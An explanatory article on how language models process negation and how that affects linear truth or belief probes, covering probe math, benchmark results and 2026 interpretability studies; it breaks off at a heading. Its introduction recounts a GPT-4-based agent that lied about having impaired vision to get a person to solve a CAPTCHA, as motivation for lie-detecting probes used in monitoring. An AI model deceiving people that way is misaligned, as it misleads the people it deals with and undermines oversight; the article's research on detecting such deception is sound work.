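# How Transformers Represent Negation, and What It Means for Belief Probes

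## What is a belief probe, and what does it assume about negation?

A belief probe, or truth probe, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it represents internally. If a probe stops working when a sentence contains the word "not", it is probably detecting something other than truth. Several methods also use negation to find or check a probe. They compare a statement with its negation and assume that the model represents the two as opposites.

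Training can cause a model's answers to differ from what it represents internally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may learn to make errors the raters cannot detect. Both problems come from the training objective, so the researchers doubt that larger models alone would fix them. They propose looking for what the model represents internally, regardless of what it outputs. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the goal as a technique for determining whether any given model believes any given statement. They recall a GPT-4-based agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have impaired vision, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal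 that it was a robot. The lie was clear from the notes, and a probe would be for cases where no such notes exist.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, says a reliable lie detector could be used for auditing, monitoring and after-the-fact investigation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models that play a character, and *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to test whether models internally endorse their own answers about being conscious.

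### Where the activations come from

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Berlin is not the capital of Germany." might be split into eight tokens, counting the full stop. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, and then each layer in a stack adds something to it. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

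This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original code and everything the earlier layers have added. Below, "activation" means the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, by taking something from the vectors of other tokens and adding it to the vector of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. It transforms what it finds there and, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, often does the work of retrieving facts. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at each layer is:

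new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "Berlin" therefore cannot contain information about a "not" that comes after it, and information about the sentence as a whole can be found only at the end of the sentence or later. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives this as the reason for reading activations at the final token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) notes that ending sentences with a full stop makes the last token the same in the true and false versions, so a probe cannot tell them apart merely by recognising the word "Germany" or "France".

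### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each one through the model, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. The model itself does not change. The researcher then looks for a direction in the space of activations along which the true statements lie towards one end and the false ones towards the other. A linear probe scores an activation h by its position along that direction:

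score = w · (h − μ) + b

Here w is the direction, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and b is a constant. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the statement is true.

Researchers choose w in different ways. Logistic regression adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Poulis and colleagues do this at every layer, without the constant b. Marks and Tegmark also use mass-mean probing, which involves no fitting and sets w to the average true activation minus the average false one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, needs no truth labels because it looks for a direction along which opposite answers to the same question get opposite scores.

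A good score on the training statements means little, so the probe is tested on statements it was not trained on. Vicidomini puts the true and false versions of a sentence either both in the training set or both in the test set, because a probe trained on one version could otherwise use the shared topic to classify the other. A harder test uses a different kind of statement, such as negated sentences for a probe trained on affirmative ones.

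A probe that passes shows only that truth, or something correlated with truth in the test data, can be read off the activations. Later layers may never use that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* lists coherence and likelihood among the things a truth probe might track instead of truth. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that researchers nonetheless describe such probes as getting at a model's "knowledge" or "beliefs", but the term "belief probe" is best taken to describe what the probe is meant to do.

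### Four sentences about Berlin

| Sentence | Association | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | yes | affirmative | true |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | no | affirmative | false |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | yes | negated | false |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. | no | negated | true |

Association is whether the things a sentence names belong together. Berlin and "capital of Germany" belong together even in the sentence "Berlin is not the capital of Germany." Polarity is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Truth depends on both. Neither determines it alone, because only half of the sentences whose terms belong together are true, and only half of the negated sentences are.

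A sentence here is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, so truth is the exclusive or (XOR) of those conditions. They are "the names belong together" and "the sentence contains a negation". The same rule can be written as a product, truth = association × polarity, where association is +1 if the names belong together and −1 if they don't, polarity is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and truth is +1 for true and −1 for false.

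The product form matters because a linear probe can add features but not multiply them. Suppose a model's activations hold association and polarity as two separate contributions and nothing else relevant. Any linear probe then gives a sentence the score α × association + β × polarity + c, for some numbers α, β and c. The two true sentences score α + β + c and −α − β + c, and the two false ones score α − β + c and −α + β + c. Both pairs average to c, so no choice of α and β can put both true sentences above both false ones. A model can therefore encode that Berlin goes with Germany, and that the sentence contains "not", without linearly encoding that the sentence is false.

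The activation still contains all the information needed to work out the truth value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present in an activation from information that a linear probe can decode. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could multiply association by polarity and get all four sentences right, but because the probe would be doing the multiplication, its success would not show that the model had done it. This is a good argument for keeping belief probes linear. If a linear probe sorts negated and affirmative sentences correctly, including new ones, some layer of the model must already have combined association and polarity.

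The table also shows why affirmative sentences are poorly suited to testing what a probe tracks. In the first two rows, association and truth coincide, so a probe trained on such sentences could be tracking either, and more affirmative sentences about capitals would not settle which. Marks and Tegmark list the association between cities and countries as one feature that a supposed truth direction might actually represent.

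### AUC, d' and results below chance

A probe's accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates "true" from "false". Research on negation often reports two measures that don't depend on this threshold. One is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a probe tracks only association, scoring a sentence +2 when the names belong together and −2 when they do not. On the two affirmative Berlin sentences, the true one scores +2 and the false one −2, so the AUC is 1. On the two negated sentences, the true one ("not the capital of France") scores −2 and the false one +2, so the AUC is 0. Pooling all four sentences gives four comparisons between a true sentence and a false one. The probe gets one right, gets one wrong and ties on two, for an AUC of 0.5. The pooled figure looks like guessing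 even though the probe's scores follow a strict rule, so affirmative and negated statements need separate results.

An AUC near 0 means that the probe scores almost every false statement above almost every true one, so reversing the sign of its direction would bring the AUC close to 1. Reversing the sign would not help with an AUC near 0.5, where the scores carry no information about the order. A general bias towards "false" can't explain an AUC near 0, because it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

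Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, expresses the same thing as a sensitivity index, d' ("d prime"). The measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well an observer tells two classes of things apart. It follows from the AUC:

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d' of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.92 gives about 2. Negative values mean reversed order, so that 0.24 gives about −1. A perfect AUC would send d' to infinity, and Laubrock therefore caps it at a level that depends on the number of statements: 4.54 for 748 pairs of true and false statements, 3.64 for 100 pairs. A result at the cap means that all or nearly all pairs came out in the right order.

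One can also compute d' for a model's own answers, scoring each statement by how much more probable the model makes the word "True" than the word "False". This makes it possible to compare what the model represents with what it answers on the same scale.

### Three assumptions about "not"

People who say that a probe "handles negation", or that a model "understands" it, may have any of three assumptions in mind.

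**The model registers "not".** Somewhere in the activations, a sentence and its negation differ by more than an extra word at one position, and this difference can affect what the model does next. This is the weakest of the three. A model satisfies it even if it encodes polarity and association side by side and never combines them.

**One direction separates true from false for both polarities.** The average activations for the four kinds of sentence in the table show what this requires. Subtracting the false affirmative average from the true affirmative one gives t_A, the direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences. The same subtraction for negated sentences gives t_N. Up to a scaling factor, Vicidomini defines t_G as the sum of t_A and t_N, and t_P as their difference. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false with the same sign for both polarities.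 The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, separates them with opposite signs, which by the table is the same as tracking association. Both names come from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024).

If t_A and t_N are equal, their difference is zero and a single direction works for every sentence. If they are exact opposites, their sum is zero, so the averages differ only by association, not by truth, and there is no general direction to find. In any case between these extremes, both t_G and t_P are nonzero.

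Even when affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction, they may need different thresholds. Suppose the four Berlin sentences, in the order of the table, score 5, 3, −1 and 1. The true sentence scores higher than the false one within each polarity, but no single threshold separates true from false, because the true and false scores are both 4 points lower for the negated sentences. *Social Priors* (2026), which estimates its truth direction by the method of Bürger and colleagues, removes this kind of shift by subtracting the average activation of each set of statements before the fit.

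**The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one.** If "Berlin is the capital of Germany" gets a probability of 0.9, "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" should get 0.1. With a logistic function, this happens exactly when the two scores before the conversion are z and −z. This property is called negation symmetry because the statement and its negation take opposite positions along the probe's direction.

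Neither of the last two assumptions implies the other. A probe might score the affirmative Germany sentence at 2 and its negation at −0.5, which is the right order, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.88 and 0.38, add up to 1.26. Conversely, a probe that responds only to polarity, with 2 for every affirmative sentence and −2 for every negated one, gives probabilities that add up to one (0.88 and 0.12) but contains no information about capitals. A probe that tracks association gives a sentence and its negation the same score, so their probabilities add up to one only if both are 0.5.

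A probe's training and use determine which of these assumptions it needs. A probe trained and used only on affirmative sentences needs none of them. A probe trained on labelled affirmative and negated sentences needs the model to register "not" and to have a direction shared by both kinds of sentence, but its scores for a statement and its negation need not sum to one. A probe trained on affirmative sentences and then applied to negated ones also needs its training to find that shared direction, even though association would fit the training data just as well. CCS's training objective pushes the two scores to sum to one, so it depends on negation symmetry.

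Researchers also use negation to check a finished probe, which requires only a looser form of symmetry. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* examines whether models' reports and beliefs stay consistent under negation. *Social Priors* uses models that each hold one of four "worlds" true and the other three false. Negation should lower the truth score for claims about a model's own world and raise it for claims about the other three. Requiring both changes makes this a better check than the sum alone, because a probe that merely responded to the word "not" would shift the scores for all four worlds in the same direction.

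## How well do language models handle "not" in tests?

Language models from 2019 often completed a negated sentence as if the "not" were missing. By 2026, two leading models could solve a set of logic problems about negation without error, but open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still often got negated questions wrong. Those failures matter for belief probes because researchers outside the large companies can only probe open-weight models.

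The benchmarks behind these results mix three tasks. In a completion task, the model continues a sentence such as "A robin is not a ___". In a reasoning task, it must infer what follows from a negated premise. For example, "The man does not own a dog" does not imply "The man does not own a mammal", because he may own a cat. In a judgement task, the model reads a whole sentence, such as "Bills are never part of birds", and answers True or False.

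Judgement is the closest of these to what a belief probe is meant to detect, and a model can fail at completion without failing at judgement. A completion test compares the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" after "A robin is not a". People rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so a good predictor of text might rank "bird" higher and still mark "A robin is not a bird" as false. A completion test also measures the model before there is a full statement to be true or false, whereas a belief probe usually reads the activations at the end of a finished statement.

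### Completing negated sentences

Much of the early work used BERT, a transformer that fills in a blanked-out word using the text on both sides. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, built 72 sentences from the word lists of a 1983 psychology experiment. Each sentence says that something is or is not in a category, and has a true or a false ending. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in 100% of the affirmative cases and 0% of the negated ones. In the 1983 experiment, an electrical response in people's brains about 400 milliseconds into processing a word similarly favoured the false ending after "not", though this response can differ from the answers people give when they have time to think.

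The 0% result does not hold for all negated sentences. Ettinger also tested 16 items from a later study, half of which were sentences people might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___" (easy or difficult). On the natural negated sentences, the larger BERT always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. On the less natural ones, it never did. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences resemble common training text. If so, neither result is good evidence of whether BERT understands "not".

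Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They built negated LAMA, a set of 42,867 negated sentences, by inserting "not" or a similar word by hand into the templates and questions of LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and its probability was slightly higher after "cannot". Across five models, the rankings of possible words before and after negation mostly had correlations above 85%.

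Their other measure shows that "not" often changed the top word, even though it left most of the ranking in place. For BERT-large, the top word stayed the same in under half of cases for seven of the eight groups of facts, and in 54% for the eighth. Some of the changes were right, as when "Lexus is not owned by ___" produced "Ferrari" instead of "Toyota", while others were nonsense.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial set of facts, with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". It filled in the blank correctly in about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only about 20% of new ones, with or without "not", so this failure was not specific to negation. They then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, using labelled examples, and it classified every new sentence correctly. Poor completion therefore did not prevent good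 judgement, though the labels may have taught BERT something it had not represented before.

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to train the completion problem away. They negated Wikipedia sentences with a rule-based program, then gave BERT each original followed by its negation with one word blanked out, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." The training penalty for this example is

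L = −log(1 − p("soul"))

This penalty is close to zero when BERT gives "soul" a low probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. The first sentence is needed because most Wikipedia sentences are not well-known facts, so without it nothing would rule out "soul". In other examples, the second sentence was a plain copy of the first, and a second penalty kept BERT's predictions close to what they had been before, so that it would not learn to avoid repetition everywhere.

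The retrained model, BERTNOT, gave the original prompt's correct answer to about 4% of negated LAMA prompts, averaged over four sources of facts. Ordinary BERT did so for about 9%. BERT's rate was low partly because it got only about 17% of the original prompts right, so it had few correct answers to repeat. On the source where BERT was most accurate, it got 29% of the original prompts right and gave the original answer to 21% of the negated ones, compared with 12% for BERTNOT.

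BERTNOT's improvement at completing negated sentences carried over only partly to reasoning. After further training on each of three inference tasks, it beat BERT by 9 points on the negated version of the smallest task, but by less than 2 points on the negated versions of the other two. The penalty used to train BERTNOT also discourages one particular word without rewarding a true ending. In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues got much the same results from truth probes on BERTNOT as on ordinary models.

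### When is repeating the answer a mistake?

Scoring by repetition assumes that a negated prompt should get a different answer from the affirmative one. Singh and colleagues argue that the same answer is sometimes right for both. "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true, because they may be about different boys. If the two sentences appear in separate documents, "America" is a reasonable prediction for the end of each.

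They illustrate this with "The boy likes to eat ___" and its negation. Suppose the sentence could be about either of two boys with different tastes. The probability of a word is then an average over the boys:

P(word | sentence) = P(first boy) × P(word | sentence, first boy) + P(second boy) × P(word | sentence, second boy)

| Who the sentence is about | Polarity | fruits | vegetables | meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
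| First boy | likes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| First boy | does not like | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second boy | likes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second boy | does not like | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Either, equally likely | likes | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Either, equally likely | does not like | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Negation changes the most likely word for each boy considered separately. If the sentence is equally likely to be about either boy, "fruits" is the most likely word, with a probability of 0.4, with or without negation. If the sentence is 90% likely to be about the first boy, negation changes the most likely word from "meat" (0.47) to "fruits" (0.56).

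Even allowing for this ambiguity, most of the errors on negated LAMA are real errors. BERT's top answer to "iOS is not developed by ___" was "Apple", which is wrong because "iOS" can only refer to one thing. Singh and colleagues expect "not" to change the answer when it is clear what a sentence refers to. But ambiguity in training text may help cause the errors. If the text often has the same ending with and without "not", a model could learn that "not" makes little difference. They offer this as a hypothesis and have tested only factual sentences, where the ambiguity is low.

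*Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) objects even to the factual sentences. Someone looking at an ostrich might well say "Birds cannot fly", and nothing in the test sentence shows that the tester means birds in general. Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore supplied the context: "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___." Repeating "sail" is wrong here, regardless of what else is known about Jessica.

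With this change, most of the tested models were sensitive to negation. The best, a RoBERTa-large (a successor of BERT) with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the excluded verb in about 8% of cases, compared with about 52% after an affirmative context, where repetition is fine. When the second sentence was about someone else, Cleopatra, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, which suggests that they can track whom a negation applies to when the text makes it clear.

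In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) repeated part of this experiment and found flaws in it. The affirmative contexts had different wording ("tries to sail as often as possible"), so the two versions differed in more than the negation. The test also counted a model as correct for not repeating a verb after "doesn't like to", even where the model would not have repeated it anyway. On one affirmative template, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb only 32% of the time.

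The stricter version of the test uses sentences like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___", and keeps only the cases where the model repeats the verb. It then adds "not" to either sentence or both, or adds "very", which doesn't reverse the meaning. The table shows how often each change stopped the repetition.

| Change | Should repetition stop? | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
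|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the first sentence | yes | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| "not" in the second sentence | yes | 44.7% | 64.7% |
| "not" in both | no | 9.7% | 43.5% |
| "very" in the second sentence | no | 42.9% | 26.0% |

Adding "very" to the second sentence affected BERT-large almost as much as adding "not" did, so its apparent sensitivity to "not" there may be a reaction to any added word. Of four models, only RoBERTa-large did roughly what it should, but it still repeated the forbidden verb in 17% of cases with "not" in the first sentence and 35% with "not" in the second. Its 43.5% with both sentences negated is hard to call a clear success. Gubelmann and Handschuh seem to be right that testing models on isolated sentences understates what they can do, but their numbers were too favourable.

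### Larger models

By 2023, researchers were also testing models that generate text from left to right. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave several of these models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". They measured error as the share of the weight on the top predictions that went to known wrong answers like "painkiller", so zero is the best score. Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model did best. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) had an error of 0.083, and GPT-3 (175 billion) had an error of 0.172. The GPT-Neo family made errors much more often when the prompt stated the fact first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___"). As in Gubelmann and Handschuh's test, the context ruled out a specific word, but these models tended to copy it.

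InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions, did slightly worse still at completion, scoring 0.195. But the further training greatly improved reasoning, raising accuracy on negated versions of two standard inference tests from 27% to 64% and from 53% to 77%. A completion score is therefore a poor guide to reasoning. InstructGPT still did poorly on one reasoning test, with questions like the one about the man without a dog. It scored 47%, where guessing gives 50%, and reminding it that the question involved negation lowered this to 40%. Truong and colleagues add that ChatGPT did well on some of the hard examples in a small trial, and warn that their findings may not hold for newer models.

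*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of model size on accuracy with negated questions depended on the prompt. It tested four model families with three kinds of prompt on NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two possible answers each, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?", with the options "speed" (correct) and "force". With a plain prompt, accuracy fell with size in three of the four families. When the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose with size in all four. GPT-3 showed both patterns, and with a prompt of intermediate strength its accuracy first fell and then rose as size increased.

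Their explanation splits the task into two skills: knowing the answer to the original question, and noticing that the question is negated. If a model knows the original answer with probability q, and independently takes the negation into account with probability n, a simplified version of the argument gives

accuracy = n × q + (1 − n) × (1 − q)

A model that never takes "not" into account (n = 0) has an accuracy of 1 − q, so it does worse as it learns more facts. One that always does (n = 1) has an accuracy of q. Take three models of increasing size, with q at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and n at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their accuracies are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.82, which form a U-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to answer the affirmative questions (q) grew steadily with size, while the ability to handle "not" (n) stayed low and then rose sharply at a point that depended on the model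 family and the prompt. They drew the 100 questions for these experiments from a subset where larger models did clearly better on the affirmative versions, so the fall in accuracy is probably steeper than it would be on an unselected set.

### Judging negated sentences

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) built a large benchmark, *This is not a Dataset*, to test whether models can judge sentences true or false. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to generate 381,300 sentences, about two-thirds of them negated. They made false claims by replacing a term with an unrelated one, such as "birds" with "human bodies". Two English speakers agreed with the labels on about 90% of a sample, though they thought people were unlikely to say most of the sentences. A model's answer was whichever of the words "True" and "False" it gave the higher probability. The table shows the models'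 accuracy on each kind of sentence, with an example.

| Example | Usual correct answer | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5-XXL | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3% | 86.1% | 83.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3% | 6.2% | 2.6% |

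LLaMA-65B, which was not trained to follow instructions, answered True to almost everything. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, which had instruction or chat training, did well on affirmative sentences but answered False to nearly every negated one. García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that these models rely on superficial cues and lack a deep understanding of negation.

The results are also compatible with a milder failure, in which Flan-T5 ranks true negated sentences above false ones but gives "True" too low a probability for both. For example, it might give "True" a probability of 0.3 for a true negated sentence and 0.1 for a false one, and so answer False to both. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can't distinguish this from a complete failure to separate true from false, but an AUC for the negated sentences alone could.

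The benchmark also measures coherence, which has the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. It counts how often a model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, whether or not the answers are correct. Flan-T5 was fully coherent on 46% of the fact groups without swapped words, compared with 1% for random answers. But a model can give opposite answers about bills and birds just by answering False to every sentence with "never". With swapped words, where the affirmative sentence is false, Flan-T5's coherence was only 1.2%.

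Training on the benchmark raised Vicuna's accuracy to 96%, above that of the human annotators. When the researchers trained it only on affirmative sentences, it got 96% of new affirmative sentences right but only about 6% of negated ones. It had apparently learned to judge whether the concepts in a sentence were associated rather than whether the sentence was true. When they trained it only on negated sentences, it got 96% of negated sentences right and under 5% of affirmative ones.

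### Tests from 2026

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models often answer negated questions wrongly, even though some of their internal components process the "not" correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was the word "not" or a prefix like "un-". The same paper cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

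Researchers also check the questions in newer benchmarks more thoroughly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a benchmark built by using rules to negate questions from existing benchmarks, then validating the results with automatic checks, language models and people.

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between open-source and frontier models on reasoning. It tested whether models can follow a stated definition of "not". In ordinary logic, "not p" means that p is false, but in some programming languages it means only that p cannot be proved, so the same rules can lead to different conclusions. The researchers generated small sets of rules, used logic software to work out the answer under each of four definitions, and turned the rules into plain English. Two frontier models got 100% on the main test set. A third,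 o4-mini, was nearly perfect except when the right answer was "undefined", where it scored 81%. The best open-source model scored between 59% and 74% depending on the definition, and the weakest between 31% and 67%. All the open-source models were also sensitive to the order of the rules on more than half of the reshuffled problems, although the order made no difference to the logic.

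## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

When a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog", the "not" may have had no effect on its computation, or it may have had an effect and the model still produced the wrong word. The answer alone doesn't show which. Two 2026 studies of the internals of open-weight models both found that "not" shifts the prediction in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. Their explanations differ on how "not" causes this shift and what limits it.

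### The right direction but the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues put 162 questions into four templates each to make 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the negated one has "not" in place of "indeed". Each pair comes with two candidate answers, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. They tested models with roughly 7 billion parameters from six families. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

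Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right candidate has the higher logit. They also measure sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the logit of "dog" rises relative to that of "frog" when the prompt is negated, regardless of which is higher.

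Suppose "frog" and "dog" have logits of 12 and 6 after the affirmative prompt, and 9 and 8 after the negated one. "Frog" goes from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to less than 3 times as likely. The pair counts as sensitive, but the model still answers the negated prompt incorrectly. The table shows, in percentages, how common this was and the effect of disabling attention in the later layers, an experiment described below.

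| Model family | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The sensitivity figures show that the accuracy near 50% isn't the result of guessing. OLMo-2, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, also provides evidence against guessing. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50%, so the early versions must have been systematically giving the affirmative answer. The results also don't depend much on the choice of "frog" and "dog". With several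 candidate answers per prompt, accuracy on negated prompts was between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity was above 97%.

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass because any shift in the right direction counts, however small. Passing shows that "not" affects the prediction, but the researchers had to follow the word through the layers to find out how.

### Following "not" through the layers

They first trained a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones, using the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase (here, "amphibian"). In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was nearly perfect by layer 4 of 32, so early attention has evidently copied some information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". But a trace of the nearby word is enough for the classifier to succeed, so this result doesn't show that the model has computed what "not an amphibian" means.

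The next task was to find which layers carry the negation to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. One way to do this is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, the copied state carried information that affected the prediction. Zhou and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the final token from the affirmative run into the negated one, a few adjacent layers at a time, and looked for cases where the model's preference flipped from "dog" to "frog".

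They also used their own method, attention sinking, which needs only one prompt. In the chosen layers, the final token can attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker that has no content, so attention there can't bring in anything from the rest of the prompt. The researchers expected this to do little other damage, because the final token already puts between 64% and 80% of its attention on those two positions. In Llama, interfering with attention in the layers around 14 caused a sharp drop in accuracy on negated prompts with both methods.

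To see what these layers contribute, the researchers used the logit lens. Because the residual stream is a running total, a word's logit is also a sum, apart from some rescaling, with one term for each addition:

logit(word) = u(word) · (token code) + u(word) · (attention output, layer 1) + u(word) · (MLP output, layer 1) + …

Here u(word) is the vector the model uses to score that word. The logit lens computes the term for one of these additions for every word in the vocabulary, then ranks the words by it. The top-ranked words are the ones the addition directly favours. The logit lens misses indirect effects, where a later layer uses the addition to compute something else.

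In the middle layers, the attention outputs at the final token favoured "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues call this construction, meaning that the model builds a representation of "not Y" and uses it to promote fitting answers. They also found signs of the alternative, suppression, in which the model promotes everything related to the subject and then demotes whatever is Y. When Y was "Europe", words such as "Europeans" were among the lowest ranked.

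To count such cases, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, check the ten highest-ranked words for each attention output in layers 10 to 18. For more than 80% of prompts, it found a word related to "not Y" in at least one layer. A similar search of the lowest-ranked words found something related to Y for more than 30% of prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

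The finding about location is more convincing than the percentages. A prompt counted if one suitable word appeared in any of nine layers, and the annotator's instructions include a worked example in which "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". There is also no matching count for affirmative prompts, even though "America" could be among the favoured words for any question about continents, negated or not. The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker still, because the words at the bottom of a logit-lens list are often hard to interpret, so even strong suppression is harder to spot. The choice between "dog" and "frog" also depends only on the difference between their logits, so lowering "frog" by 2 has the same effect as raising "dog" by 2.

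In the last step, the MLPs, mainly those between layers 17 and 25, turn the representation of "not Y" into specific answers. The researchers interpreted these MLPs using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They found features like this for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected, so this part of the account is based on a few examples.

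### How later attention restores "frog"

If layer 14 represents the negation correctly, something after it must interfere. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sinking attention at the final token from a given layer through the last. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% when they started at layer 17. All six models improved, and the best starting point was always in the second half of the network. By that depth, accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level, so the model lost little without the later attention.

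The researchers attribute the failure to shortcut heads. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and each head draws on its own selection of tokens. On this account, some of the later heads promote words that often occur with "amphibian", regardless of how "not" changes the sentence's meaning. The four Berlin sentences showed the same kind of association, but here it directly affects the output.

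Shortcut heads can explain only part of the failures. Even with later attention disabled, Llama got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, and the best model got 31% wrong. These error rates are slightly too low, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts.

Attention heads also work against each other when "not" is part of an instruction. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Write about a trip to Paris. Do not mention the Eiffel." and disabled attention heads one at a time. The heads that lowered the forbidden word's probability most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. As in Zhou and colleagues' account, the suppression mostly comes first and later heads partly undo it. But avoiding a forbidden word is a different task from completing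 a negated statement, and the prompt itself contains the forbidden word.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

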